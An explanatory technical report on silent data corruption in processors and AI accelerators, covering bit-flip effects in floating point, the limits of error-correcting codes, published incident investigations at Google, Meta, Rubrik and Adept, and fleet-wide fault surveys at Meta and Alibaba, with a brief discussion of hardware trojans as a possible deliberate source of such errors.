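# Silent data corruption in large computing fleets as evidence about undetected arithmetic errors

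## Background on silent errors, faulty chips and hardware trojans

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without any crash, exception or log entry to signal the error. In 2021 Google and Meta published their first reports on processors in their data centres that repeatedly miscalculated. Alibaba, ByteDance, Amazon and others have since described the same problem in their fleets, including in the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that train large AI models. A faulty device is a processor core, a whole processor or an accelerator that repeatedly produces SDC. Google's engineers call a faulty core "mercurial".

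In a July 2025 engineering post, Meta warned that some corrupted training runs take weeks or months to show visible signs. For computer security, this raises the question of whether arithmetic errors deliberately built into a chip, and meant to stay hidden, could also go unnoticed for that long. Accidental and deliberate errors affect software in the same way, since in both cases a circuit returns a wrong number and the machine keeps running. They can differ in how many chips have the flaw and in whether someone chose the conditions under which it appears.

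### Arithmetic circuits and flipped bits

A chip's datapath consists of the circuits that carry and transform numbers, as opposed to its memory and control logic. In an AI accelerator, much of the datapath is an array of multiply-accumulate units, circuits that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Matrix multiplication repeats this step many times. To compute one entry of the product of matrices A and B, the hardware multiplies a row of A by a column of B, pair by pair, and adds up the results. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, one entry takes 4,096 steps and the whole product takes about 69 billion. Such products dominate the training of large language models (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*), so a faulty multiply-accumulate unit contributes to much of what the model computes.

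How much harm one wrong bit does depends on where in the number it lies. Computers store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in AI training, has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and seven fraction bits *m*, and for ordinary values they stand for

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × 1.*m*

where 1.*m* is a binary number between 1 and 2. The number 0.5 has sign 0, exponent 126 and a fraction of zeros. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, derive the effect of a flip in each field, and for 0.5 their formulas give these results:

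| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |

Flipping one bit in the fraction of a floating-point number changes the number by at most half its size, but flipping one in the exponent can make it many orders of magnitude larger or bring it close to zero. Lei and colleagues saw errors on this scale in a real GPU. When the correct entry of a matrix product was −8.58 × 10^20, the GPU sometimes returned a value near zero, sometimes a large number with the opposite sign, and sometimes infinity.

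Treating silent errors as single bit flips is a simplification. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used fault injection to simulate permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. Fault injection means deliberately inserting errors, in a simulation or in running software, to study their effects. About half of the corrupted values were zeros. Among the rest, fewer than 40% of bit-flip errors involved only one bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. Infinities and "not a number" codes, which training software most readily checks for, made up about 1% of the corruption.

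The size of an error also determines whether a quick check will detect it. A checksum test uses the fact that if C = AB, the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. For matrices of size 4,096, this takes over a thousand times fewer steps than repeating the product. But floating-point rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the test has to allow small differences. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, a 2026 paper on bfloat16 products, the test caught most exponent flips and slightly fewer sign flips. It rarely caught flips in the high fraction bits and never caught those in the low ones. Bit-wise replay is stricter. It repeats the computation on the same or another device and requires every bit of the result to match, but this doubles the work.

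### What a fault can lead to

A fault in a circuit has four possible outcomes. It is masked if the program's output stays correct, for instance because the program multiplies the wrong value by zero or never uses it. It may cause a crash, or a hang in which the program stops making progress. It may lead to a reported error, when a hardware detector detects the problem and either repairs it or raises an alarm. The fourth is silent data corruption (SDC), in which the program finishes normally but its output is wrong. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), Meta's first report, gives the example of a processor that computes 2 × 3, returns 5 and logs nothing. The same device can produce all four outcomes at different times, so repeated crashes on a single core sometimes reveal a fault that also causes silent errors.

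Error-correcting codes (ECC), the standard defence against corrupted data, do little against wrong arithmetic. When a chip writes a number to memory, ECC adds check bits computed from that number. When the chip reads the number back, it tests whether the number and check bits still agree. The common type corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. This works because what comes out of memory should equal what went in. A multiplier's output is a new number, so there is no earlier copy it should match. If the multiplier is wrong, ECC computes valid check bits for the wrong value. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) traces this path on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, where a corrupted sum passes through protected caches into main memory without an interrupt. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) rule out ECC-protected memory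 as the source of the silent data corruption they traced at ByteDance.

Some chips check their own arithmetic, for example with a residue check, which compares remainders. Divided by 3, 7 and 8 leave remainders of 1 and 2, whose product is 2, so the answer, 56, must also leave a remainder of 2. Flipping any single bit of 56 changes its remainder and reveals the error. Broad coverage, however, requires a lot of extra circuitry and energy. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that duplicating a block of logic and comparing the two outputs more than doubles its area and energy use. Parity schemes, which predict whether the output should contain an odd or even number of ones, can add over 20% overhead even after designers relax their guarantees. Much of the datapath in ordinary data-centre chips therefore goes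 unchecked.

### How devices become faulty

Some faults come from the chip's design. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a cache controller that malfunctions only in a particular power state, a corner case the designers missed. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a bug is present in most or all chips of a batch, whereas manufacturing defects usually affect different chips in different places.

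A defective chip that passes its manufacturing tests is called a test escape. Mitra and colleagues, writing from Google, report that manufacturers often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical, while the tests that data-centre operators run can last hours. Some test escapes give wrong results from the first day. Others have a weak spot that fails only once the chip is in use, which engineers call early-life failure. Ageing is the gradual weakening of circuits with use, and wear-out is its final stage, when a chip has run beyond its rated life.

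Operators disagree about how much ageing matters. Mitra and colleagues do not consider end-of-life ageing the likely cause of the failures Google sees in service, because most occur well before the end of a chip's expected life. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found only 25% of their SDC cases in tests before deployment and 40% around a year after it. They blame cumulative degradation, and cite the vendor's suggestion that heavy computation slowly alters the electrical resistance of the circuits. A GPU's error rate also typically rose once the errors had begun, which fits that account. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since Dixit and colleagues apply "early-life failure" to latent weaknesses that surface at any time within a device's expected life. ByteDance's dates are also based on when errors were discovered, so a GPU that first attracts attention after twelve months may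 have made earlier errors that nobody saw.

A faulty device gives wrong results repeatedly, but not necessarily every time. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a stuck-at fault, which permanently fixes one point in a circuit at 0 or 1, from a timing fault, in which a signal arrives slightly too late and only at certain voltages or clock speeds. Even a permanent defect can cause seemingly erratic errors in a program. Vavelidou and colleagues found processors on which the same instruction, with the same inputs, gave different answers depending on what the chip had been doing just before. Running a calculation twice on one device can therefore expose a fault, but two matching answers do not rule one out.

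A soft error occurs when a neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from the chip's own packaging, flips a bit once without damaging the device. Repeating the calculation almost always gives the right answer, and later tests of the chip find no fault. Meta's 2025 post gives a rate of about one fault per million devices for soft errors and about one per thousand for the silent errors the company now sees. A faulty device, by contrast, can keep corrupting results until somebody removes it, but this also gives testers more than one chance to catch it.

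### How one device affects a whole training run

Data-parallel training lets many devices train one model together. Each group of devices holds a complete copy of the model and, at each step, computes a gradient from its own share of the data. The gradient indicates, for every weight (adjustable number) in the model, how a small change to that weight would affect the model's error. The groups exchange their gradients over the network, average them and apply the same update to every copy, so the copies stay identical. The software periodically saves the weights as a checkpoint, from which the run can restart after a failure.

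Suppose 1,000 copies of a model train together and average their gradients, and one device turns a gradient value of 0.5 into 0.75. The average for that weight shifts by 0.00025, and every copy applies the shifted average. If the highest exponent bit flips instead, the average jumps to about 1.7 × 10^35, which engineers are much more likely to notice. In both cases the copies still have matching weights after the update, so comparing their weights does not reveal the error.

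The effect of an error also depends on the kind of value it corrupts. Tyagi and colleagues contrast an activation, an intermediate result that a training step uses and then discards, with a weight gradient, whose error passes directly into the model's parameters. Any checkpoint saved afterwards contains the corrupted parameters. To recover a clean model, engineers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the first error, so they need to know when it occurred.

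### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden alteration of a chip's circuits. Its trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is the resulting harmful effect. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating trojans in chip designs, sorts them by effect into those that change a chip's function, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. A trojan that causes wrong arithmetic belongs to the first group.

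Triggers are typically rare conditions, so that the trojan stays inactive while engineers verify the design and test the finished chips. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to only one of the 2^*n* combinations of *n* input bits. With 32 bits, a random input would set it off about once in 4.3 billion tries. The paper attributes the opportunity to insert trojans to the outsourcing of chip fabrication to cut costs, though an alteration can enter at any stage from the specification to the factory.

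The stage at which a hardware trojan is inserted affects who can find it. A trojan in the design reaches every chip made from that design, as an ordinary design bug does. It can cause a shared error, which every machine of that design makes in the same way, so comparing two of them does not reveal it. Most manufacturing defects are easier to find by comparison, because a healthy chip of the same model will give a different answer.

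### Detection delay and spread

One measure of how serious an undetected fault becomes is detection delay, the time from the first wrong result to identification of the faulty device. It includes the time before anybody notices a symptom and the time engineers then spend on diagnosis. Proving that a particular chip is defective can take months of expert work, according to Mitra and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs before they suspected the hardware.

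Spread is how far a wrong result travels from the device that produced it, into files, other machines, checkpoints or model weights. A long delay before detection gives an error more time to spread, but data-parallel training can carry it to every copy of a model in a single step.

Every count of faulty devices includes only those whose errors were detected. Mitra and colleagues call Google's figures a lower bound. They recall tests that seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer bad chips, until further testing found many more. Dimitris Gizopoulos of the University of Athens writes in Computer Architecture Today that the often-quoted rate of one chip in a thousand refers to chips with a known defect, and that the number of wrong results per day remains unknown. Published detection delays have the same bias, because they include only errors that were eventually detected.

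## Incident reports of four silent faults

Engineers at Google, Meta, Rubrik (a data-security company) and Adept (an AI start-up that trained its own models) have each published an account of how they tracked down a silent fault. The Google, Meta and Rubrik cases involved ordinary processors, while Adept's began in a training run spread over many machines with accelerators. The hardware reported no error in any of the four cases, so the engineers had to trace the damage back to the device.

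### Wrong answers from a data pipeline at Google

A large data-analysis pipeline at Google started giving wrong answers for one class of computations. The engineers traced the change to an update of a low-level library, shared code on which many other programs depend. The update was correct, although wrong answers after an update usually mean that it contains a bug. Govindaraju (2021) used the incident to introduce Google's "mercurial" cores in *Cores that don't count*, and *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), on DSHR's Blog, reprints the passage.

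The update made heavier use of some instructions that programs had rarely needed before, and on a small number of machines those instructions gave wrong results. The same few machines kept producing the errors, whereas a bug in the library would have affected every server that ran it. Google's engineers attributed the errors to manufacturing defects, which they could detect only by comparing each result with the expected answer.

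A defect in a circuit used only by a few rare instructions has no effect until a program runs them. The faulty cores may therefore have been in Google's data centres for a long time while producing very few wrong results. Google did not say when it updated the library or found the faulty cores, so the detection delay is unknown. Mitra and colleagues write that Google learned of defective chips of this kind in 2016 or 2017, four or five years before Google's paper appeared.

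The pipeline's wrong answers led to a wider search, which turned up other faulty cores and many kinds of damage:

- Some cores broke the rules of locks, which stop two programs from changing the same data at once. Applications crashed or corrupted their data.
- In a storage system, errors during garbage collection, the routine deletion of data that nothing uses any more, destroyed data that was still in use.
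- A database index became corrupted, so some queries gave right or wrong results depending on which copy of the database, and so which core, answered them.
- Text strings showed repeated flips at one particular bit position, a pattern that a programming mistake was unlikely to cause.
- Errors in the state of the operating system's kernel crashed processes and whole machines.
- Other faults affected the loading and storing of data, vector instructions (which process several numbers at once) and the coordination of memory between cores.

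Only part of this list concerns arithmetic. A broken lock or a bad load is a fault in control or memory circuits, and the paper does not separate such cases from arithmetic errors.

One faulty core made a consistent mistake in AES, the standard encryption algorithm. When it decrypted data it had encrypted itself, it recovered the original, but any other core that tried to decrypt the same data got gibberish. To see how two errors can cancel, suppose a simple cipher encrypts a number by adding a key of 3 and decrypts it by subtracting the key. A core that misreads the key as 4 both times turns 10 into 14 and then back into 10, so a check on that core succeeds. A healthy core subtracts 3 from 14 and gets 11 instead of 10.

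The usual test of encryption software, which encrypts text and then decrypts it, cannot reveal the AES fault if both steps run on the faulty core. Data encrypted by that core is readable only there, so an operator who follows the normal remedy and scraps the processor loses the easiest way to recover the data. Google's *Silent Data Corruption* suggests that cloud customers encrypt on one processor and decrypt on another. It also recommends extra software checks on encryption keys and metadata, where a single error can make a lot of other data unusable.

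Google estimated that it had a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines but withheld the exact rate for business reasons, so the figure gives only an order of magnitude. Google's paper provides stronger evidence that a minor, correct software change can cause a dormant defect to produce wrong results across a service.

### Missing files at Meta

At Meta, the symptom was missing data. The company stores many files compressed and decompresses them on request using Spark, a system that splits large jobs among many machines. Before decompressing a file, the software computed its size and skipped it if the result was zero. For some nonempty files, the computation returned zero, so the software never wrote them to the output database. An application that kept a list of the files then found that some were missing, and the query system reported critical data loss.

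The same job, scheduled on a cluster of machines, lost files on some runs but not others, and little in the evidence suggested a faulty processor. Dixit and colleagues report that several teams had to turn on logging at every step on every worker machine before they could narrow the problem down to one host. That host's system event logs and kernel logs were clean, and Meta's monitoring showed no symptom of failure.

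The engineers then simplified the job until the fault became predictable. They reduced it from many machines to one, but the errors were still sporadic, because the program ran as several threads that could land on different cores. With a single thread, the errors became consistent. They occurred on core 59, and only for certain numbers. The operation at fault was raising a number to a power, which the size calculation used. The correct values for 1.1^53 and 1.1^68 below follow from ordinary arithmetic, and the rest are Meta's:

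| Calculation, rounded down | Result on core 59 | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^−3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1^3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1^53 | 0 | 156 |
| 1.1^68 | 0 | 652 |
| 1.1^78 | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1^107 | 32,809 | 26,854 |

The failing inputs don't look special. The software computes *x*^*y* as 2^(*y* × log₂ *x*), so it computes 1.1^53 as 2^7.288 and 1.1^52 as 2^7.150. A test that tried only the exponents 52 and 78 would have passed the core as healthy. Some of the errors are also harder to notice than others. A file size of zero makes a file disappear, while 32,809 is only 22% too high and looks like any other file size. According to Dixit and colleagues, wrong sizes like this could leave files cut off in the wrong place, without an end-of-file marker.

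To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to see what the processor was executing. The program was written in Scala, which runs on the Java virtual machine. The virtual machine translates the code into processor instructions while the program runs. An ordinary debugger could not step through it. The engineers had the virtual machine print the instructions it generated, which came to 430,000 lines of assembly code. They removed bookkeeping code, calls to outside libraries and jumps to fixed memory addresses, and supplied by hand the inputs and memory layout that the remaining code needed. The reduced program reproduced the error in 60 lines. The engineers stepped through these lines, inspected each result and found the faulty instruction.

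*Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* reports that other machines also failed the short program when Meta ran it across its fleet as a test. Neither account gives the number of machines or explains why they failed in the same way. The manufacturing process may tend to produce the same defect, or the design may have a weakness that small differences between chips expose.

Meta did not publish a detection delay for this case, so it is unknown how long core 59 had been giving wrong answers before the missing files were noticed. Dixit and colleagues write that silent errors can take months of engineering time to debug, and Meta's investigations began in 2018, about three years before the paper. The errors spread from one core into a shared database and then into an application, and neither the database nor the application could detect that a wrong multiplication or logarithm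 had caused a file to go missing.

### Failed decryption at Rubrik

Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) is the only one of the four accounts that dates both the first symptom and the capture of the machine. Around April 2024, the company's cloud storage engine, Colossus, began reporting that it could not decrypt some of its own data. Colossus uses AES-GCM, a form of encryption that attaches a 16-byte authentication tag to each piece of data. Software computes the tag from the encrypted data and a secret key. Before decrypting, it computes the tag again and rejects the data if the two tags differ. The tag is meant to reveal tampering, but it detects accidental corruption equally well.

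Rubrik's engineers assumed that the bug was in their code. The failures affected both stored data and the encrypted keys that protect it, so the engineers audited the shared layers that handle storage and keys. They searched for race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of parallel tasks) and wrote tests that fed the code random inputs. None of the bugs they found could have caused the failures, so they began to suspect the encryption library.

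The engineers made progress by adding two checks to the live system. The software decrypted each key immediately after encrypting it, then decrypted it again from the saved copy. If only the second check had failed, the storage system would have been at fault. About two months later both failed, so the encrypted data was already bad before it reached the disk. In the samples the engineers examined, the tag was wrong and the rest looked normal.

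The error records also showed that within any given period, all the failures came from one node, a virtual machine rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. By the time Rubrik made the connection, Azure had recycled that node as a matter of routine. The errors came back roughly every two months, and suspect nodes twice disappeared before anyone could examine them. In mid-2025 the engineers caught one while it was still running and stopped the system from giving it new work.

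With the machine under their control, they could reproduce the error in a loop of millions of encryptions and decryptions. It appeared with two Go encryption libraries and a third library called from Python. It disappeared when they used a version that avoided the processor's special encryption instructions. They then tested the two halves of AES-GCM separately. The half that encrypts the data ran billions of times without an error, while the half that computes the tag failed within a few million tries.

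The tag calculation, called GHASH, processes the encrypted data in 16-byte blocks. With *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on for the blocks and *H* for a secret value derived from the key, each step computes

*Y*ᵢ = (*Y*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *C*ᵢ) · *H*

The symbol ⊕ is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The dot is multiplication in a finite field, where the product of two non-zero values is never zero. If one step's result is wrong by *e*, the next multiplication turns the error into *e* · *H*, the one after that into *e* · *H*², and so on. None of these is zero, so a single wrong product always leads to a wrong tag. Few calculations have this property. In Meta's decompression software, for example, a wrong product could pass as a valid file size.

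Processors carry out this field multiplication with an instruction named PCLMULQDQ, which performs carry-less multiplication. Ordinary long multiplication adds up shifted copies of one number and carries digits between columns. The carry-less kind combines the copies by XOR, so no column affects its neighbour. In binary, 3 times 3 becomes 110 ⊕ 011 = 101, which is 5, not 9. Rubrik's engineers wrote a small program that called the instruction directly and compared each answer with one computed in software. On iteration 19,690,169 the two differed:

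| | Hexadecimal value |
|---|---|
| Operand A | c57ded290fecde69b4c724259c54dcf0 |
| Operand B | f7db6ff66057b68c9b60371f02762cc4 |
| Correct product | 556f27e77e03aa93a418d6d4672077c0 |
| Product from the processor | 556f27e77e03ab93a418d6d4672077c0 |

The instruction multiplies one 64-bit half of each operand, here the lower halves. The processor got one bit of the product wrong. Bit 72, counting from zero at the right, was 1 instead of 0, which changed one hexadecimal digit from a to b. In a carry-less product of two 64-bit numbers, bit 72 is the XOR of 55 one-bit products, so an error in any one of them would flip it. Rubrik called the result a "ghost carry".

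Rubrik's own check suggests that the fault was less regular than the company implies by calling it deterministic. When the software decrypts a key, it recomputes the tag from the same encrypted data. If a given pair of operands always produced the same wrong product, the second tag would normally contain the same error as the first and the two would match, much as the AES errors cancelled on Google's faulty core. The tags did not match, so either the instruction sometimes gave the right answer for the same operands, or the two calculations differed in some other way, such as running on different cores. Without this irregularity, Rubrik's check on a single machine would have missed the fault.

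Standard stress tests for memory and processors, such as memtest86, mprime and stress-ng, had not detected the fault. They do not use the carry-less multiply instruction in the patterns that triggered the error, and they would have had to try very many operands to find one that failed. The machine did other computation correctly and showed no crashes or instability. The engineers ran their own test on another virtual machine with the same Intel processor model and found no error, which suggests a defect in one piece of hardware, not in the design. Microsoft's Azure team could not determine a definitive root cause, but it repaired the underlying hardware, and Rubrik has not seen the error since.

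Detection took more than a year from the first reports, and nearly all of that time was spent on diagnosis because the symptom was plain from the start. The delay may have been longer, since a bad tag does no visible harm until somebody tries to read the data. Rubrik examined only one of the suspect nodes, so its conclusion that a single physical host caused all the failures is based on their pattern and on the fact that they stopped after the repair.

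The errors had spread into customers' stored data, but they did little permanent damage. Only the tags were wrong, so the engineers could decrypt the data without checking the tags and verify it against separate checksums that Colossus had stored. This worked because the fault was in the multiplier. If it had been in the circuits that encrypt the data, the contents could have been wrong.

### A training run at Adept

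Neural network training has no equivalent of an authentication tag. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, describe a run at Adept in which the loss, which measures the model's error, suddenly became NaN ("not a number"). They suspected hardware almost at once because, in their experience, a modern and properly initialised model very rarely goes from normal values to NaN in a single step for any other reason. When they restarted the run from its last good checkpoint on the same machines, the loss followed the same curve, but the NaN came at a different step.

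This suggested a fault but did not prove one, because two healthy machines can produce different results. Accelerators add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Adept's engineers therefore put the run into a deterministic mode, which fixes the order of every operation so that repeated runs should match exactly.

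The repeated runs matched digit for digit until a NaN appeared, at a different step each time. A later run had no NaN at that stage, but its loss differed very slightly from the loss in all the earlier runs. The loss curve looked normal, and the counters for memory errors corrected or detected by ECC showed nothing unusual. The hardware that sometimes ruined a run outright was apparently also making small errors that nobody would have noticed without an identical run for comparison.

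To find the machine, the engineers ran the same deterministic training job separately on every machine until one gave a different answer, which happened within the first 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). After they replaced it, the training run continued for weeks without a NaN. From later experience, they report that a faulty machine usually gives a different answer within 1,000 seconds, rarely takes up to 10,000 and almost never takes longer. Those times cover only faults that the test could catch, which would exclude a fault that appeared once a month or only with numbers that the test job never produced.

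A simpler test of matrix multiplication alone only sometimes confirmed that a machine was faulty. A whole training job also uses memory, the links between chips and the transfer of data to and from the host processor. Elsen and colleagues concluded that a calculation was going wrong in a part of the hardware without ECC, but their test identified the faulty machine, not the faulty circuit. Adept's case is therefore weaker evidence about arithmetic units than Meta's or Rubrik's.

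The engineers then looked for checks that could run during training. In the data-parallel training they used, every machine holds the same weights and the same optimiser state, the running statistics that help determine the size of each update. Adept had each machine regularly compute a checksum of both and compare it with the other machines' checksums. This adds little overhead, since the machines exchange only a few bytes. If one machine makes an error while updating its copy of the weights, its checksum will differ from the rest.

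Comparing checksums does not reveal an error in a gradient, because every machine applies the same gradient and the weights still match. Elsen and colleagues say that only repeating the calculation can detect such an error. Some training software already repeats part of the calculation to save memory, discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Comparing the two versions would provide a partial check with little extra work. They add that developers were abandoning this technique because the recomputation slows training. The checksum comparison also fails when training software divides the weights among the machines, as it often does for large models, because the machines no longer hold copies of the same weights.

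At first the checksums followed the expected pattern, with one machine differing from all the others. Then a third of the machines reported one checksum and two thirds another. So many machines could not have made the same mistake independently. The split came from the way they share the summed gradients. The machines form a ring, and once one of them holds the finished total for some of the weights, it passes the total to its neighbour, which copies it and passes it on. With nine machines, the total makes eight hops, and if a bit flips on the sixth, the last three machines all receive the same wrong number.

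If the bit flips on the third hop instead, six machines end up with wrong results and three with correct ones. The split is again three against six, so the engineers could not assume that the majority was correct. An error during the earlier stage, while the machines are still adding up the gradients, reaches all nine, so their checksums still match.

Adept gives no dates, so the only known part of its detection delay is the final machine-by-machine test, which took 17 minutes or less. It is unclear how long the machine had been making errors before the first NaN. Elsen and colleagues ask whether the same thing had happened in their earlier training runs, and with what effect, but they have no answer. For future runs, they rely on the likelihood that hardware which makes undetectable errors will eventually make a detectable one, so that engineers can then return to a checkpoint from well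 before the problem. This is reasonable for a defect that causes several kinds of error, as theirs did, but it offers little protection against one that produces only small errors in gradients.

### The four cases compared

| | Google | Meta | Rubrik | Adept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First symptom | Wrong answers from a data pipeline | Missing files | Data that would not decrypt | Loss suddenly became NaN |
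| First suspicion | Update to a shared library | Not published | Storage and key-handling code | Hardware |
| What exposed the device | Errors kept coming from the same few machines | Logging on every machine, then a test on single cores | Decrypting straight after encrypting, then matching failures to nodes | Identical training job on every machine |
| Detection delay | Not published | Not published | More than a year, nearly all of it diagnosis | Last test took under 17 minutes; total not published |
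| Spread | Pipeline results; other faulty cores damaged storage, databases and encrypted data | Output database and the application that used it | Tags on stored data and keys; contents recoverable | Potentially every copy of the model; effect on earlier runs unknown |

Diagnosis was faster at Adept than at Rubrik, partly because Adept's engineers could test every machine they used. Rubrik rented virtual machines, and the suspect ones kept disappearing. Adept also considered hardware from the beginning, while Rubrik spent months looking for a software bug.

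### Faults that never reach an incident report

Each of these investigations began after an obvious failure, when files vanished, a tag did not match or a number turned into NaN. Engineers found the slightly wrong loss at Adept and the file size that was 22% too high at Meta only because the same hardware had also made more obvious errors. A device that made only subtle errors would give engineers no reason to investigate, so it would not appear in any report. Case reports also cannot show how common faulty devices are, because that requires testing a known number of machines, as the operators of large server fleets have done.

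Published cases also tend to come from investigations that succeeded. Bronson's *Core dump epidemiology* describes an exception, a 2026 case at OpenAI. Rockset, a data service behind ChatGPT, was crashing in ways that no plausible software bug could explain. In some crashes the stack pointer, which tells the processor where a program keeps its temporary data, was off by eight bytes. The engineers ruled out faulty hardware early on because the crashes came from several regions and types of machine.

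That reasoning was wrong because there were two separate problems. The team had ChatGPT write a script to classify every crash of the past year. The crashes with the shifted stack pointer came from one region, had a clear starting date and never occurred on machines that had been running for a long time. This pattern fitted a single faulty physical host in Azure that affected whichever virtual machine was running on it. The remaining crashes came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. According to InfoQ (2026), the faulty host had raised no machine-check exception, the signal with which a processor reports an internal error.

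The crashes with the shifted stack pointer ended when OpenAI stopped using the host, but several weeks of stress testing never reproduced the fault. The evidence of a hardware fault is strong but circumstantial, because it includes no failing instruction and no pair of operands like the ones that Rubrik printed. If the two sets of crashes had overlapped more closely, the engineers might have blamed the library for both and kept the host in service.

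Mitra and colleagues report that Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to their manufacturers for detailed analysis, choosing those that seem most worth studying. It replaces most of the others because a full diagnosis would cost too much. Even the manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the returned chips, and another 7% were damaged in transit.

A chip may be faulty even if the manufacturer reports "no trouble found". Manufacturers often cannot run a customer's full workload, so they repeat their own tests, which the chip has already passed. Some returned chips may have a design bug instead of a manufacturing defect. Others may be healthy, because engineers who cannot tell which chip in a group is at fault sometimes send back the whole group. Nobody established what was wrong with these chips, so they leave a gap in the record of whether anyone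 has ever tampered with a chip's arithmetic.

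## Surveys of faulty processors in server fleets

An operator who wants to learn how common faulty processors are has to test a known number of them, including ones that nobody suspects. Google, Meta and Alibaba have done this with the general-purpose processors (CPUs) in their data centres. Alibaba found 361 faulty processors per million, while Google and Meta each reported about 1,000 per million. The higher figure, usually quoted as "one in 1,000", has become the standard estimate. The three companies used different tests and definitions of a faulty processor, and their tests missed some faults.

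### Fleetscanner and Ripple at Meta

Meta used to test each new processor for a few hours, and afterwards tested only samples of its fleet. It relied on error logs to reveal any later fault. Silent errors don't appear in the logs, so since 2019 the company has tested its servers throughout their working lives. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the two tools it uses.

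Fleetscanner takes advantage of the times when a server is out of service anyway:

1. A server needs a firmware upgrade, a new operating-system kernel, a reinstallation or a repair, so Meta moves its work to other machines.
2. Fleetscanner selects tests that suit the type of machine and the time available.
3. The tests run for several minutes. They execute chosen sequences of instructions on known inputs and compare each result with a stored correct answer.
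4. If all the results match, the server goes back to work after its maintenance. If any result is wrong, Meta quarantines the server for investigation.

Ripple tests servers while they are working, using tests that Meta's engineers adapted from Fleetscanner. Each test lasts a few hundred milliseconds at most, so the application sharing the processor loses little time. The engineers measured how much the tests slowed each type of workload and limited Ripple accordingly. Ripple stays on permanently, so when they discover a new kind of fault, they can check the whole fleet for it within a couple of weeks, without waiting for each server's next maintenance.

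| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Server during the test | Out of service | Doing live work |
| Tests run | About 68 million in total | About 2.5 billion a month |
| Machine time used | About 127 years in total | About 3 years a month |
| Share of detected faults that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both found | About 6 months | About 15 days |

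The detection figures cover a large subset of the defects in one family of processor faults. Dixit and colleagues found that the shares detected by Fleetscanner and Ripple varied with the type of defect. Fleetscanner's long, uninterrupted tests missed some faults that Ripple caught, because those faults appeared only when a processor switched frequently between test instructions and other work.

The percentages are shares of the faults that at least one tool found, so they exclude any that both missed. The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many both missed. For every 100 faults detected, Fleetscanner found 93, and Ripple found 70 of those, or about 75%. If Ripple also found 75% of all faults, its 77 detections imply a total of about 102, including about two that both tools missed. This estimate assumes that the tools miss faults independently. Ripple's tests are adapted from Fleetscanner's,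 so the tools probably tend to miss the same faults, and the true number missed by both is likely to be higher.

A processor that passes a test can also become faulty later. Meta's engineers ran the same calculation on one device every day, and the calculation started to fail only after six months. How long a fault goes undetected therefore depends partly on how often processors are tested. Meta reported in 2025 that Fleetscanner tests the fleet every 45 to 60 days and Ripple does so within days. A fault that only Fleetscanner can trigger may corrupt results for up to two months before the next test.

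### A million processors at Alibaba

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, give the most detailed public figures. They tested more than one million processors from one manufacturer, in 28 data centres across 14 countries, over 32 months from January 2021. The manufacturer supplied 633 test programs that imitate cloud workloads, and Alibaba ran each for the same length of time. The manufacturer confirmed every processor counted as faulty.

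The overall rate was 3.61 per 10,000, or about one processor in 2,770. Alibaba tested at four stages:

| When the test found the fault | Faulty processors per million | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 77.6 | 21% |
| On delivery to the data centre | 18.0 | 5% |
| After system installation, before live work | 230.6 | 64% |
| In regular tests during service | 34.8 | 10% |

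Alibaba therefore caught 90% of these processors before they entered production. It repeats the regular tests every three months, and some processors failed after passing several earlier rounds. Other faults escaped the tests and disrupted services. One faulty processor caused a service to report valid data as invalid 26 times in about four and a half hours.

Wang and colleagues studied 27 faulty processors in detail. Nineteen made calculation errors, and the other eight failed to keep data consistent when several threads used it at once. The calculation errors affected integer and floating-point arithmetic and vector instructions. On one processor, the faulty instruction was a vector instruction that multiplies and adds in a single step. On two others, the main suspected cause was an instruction that computes the arctangent. About half of the faulty processors had only one defective core,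 and in the rest every core was defective.

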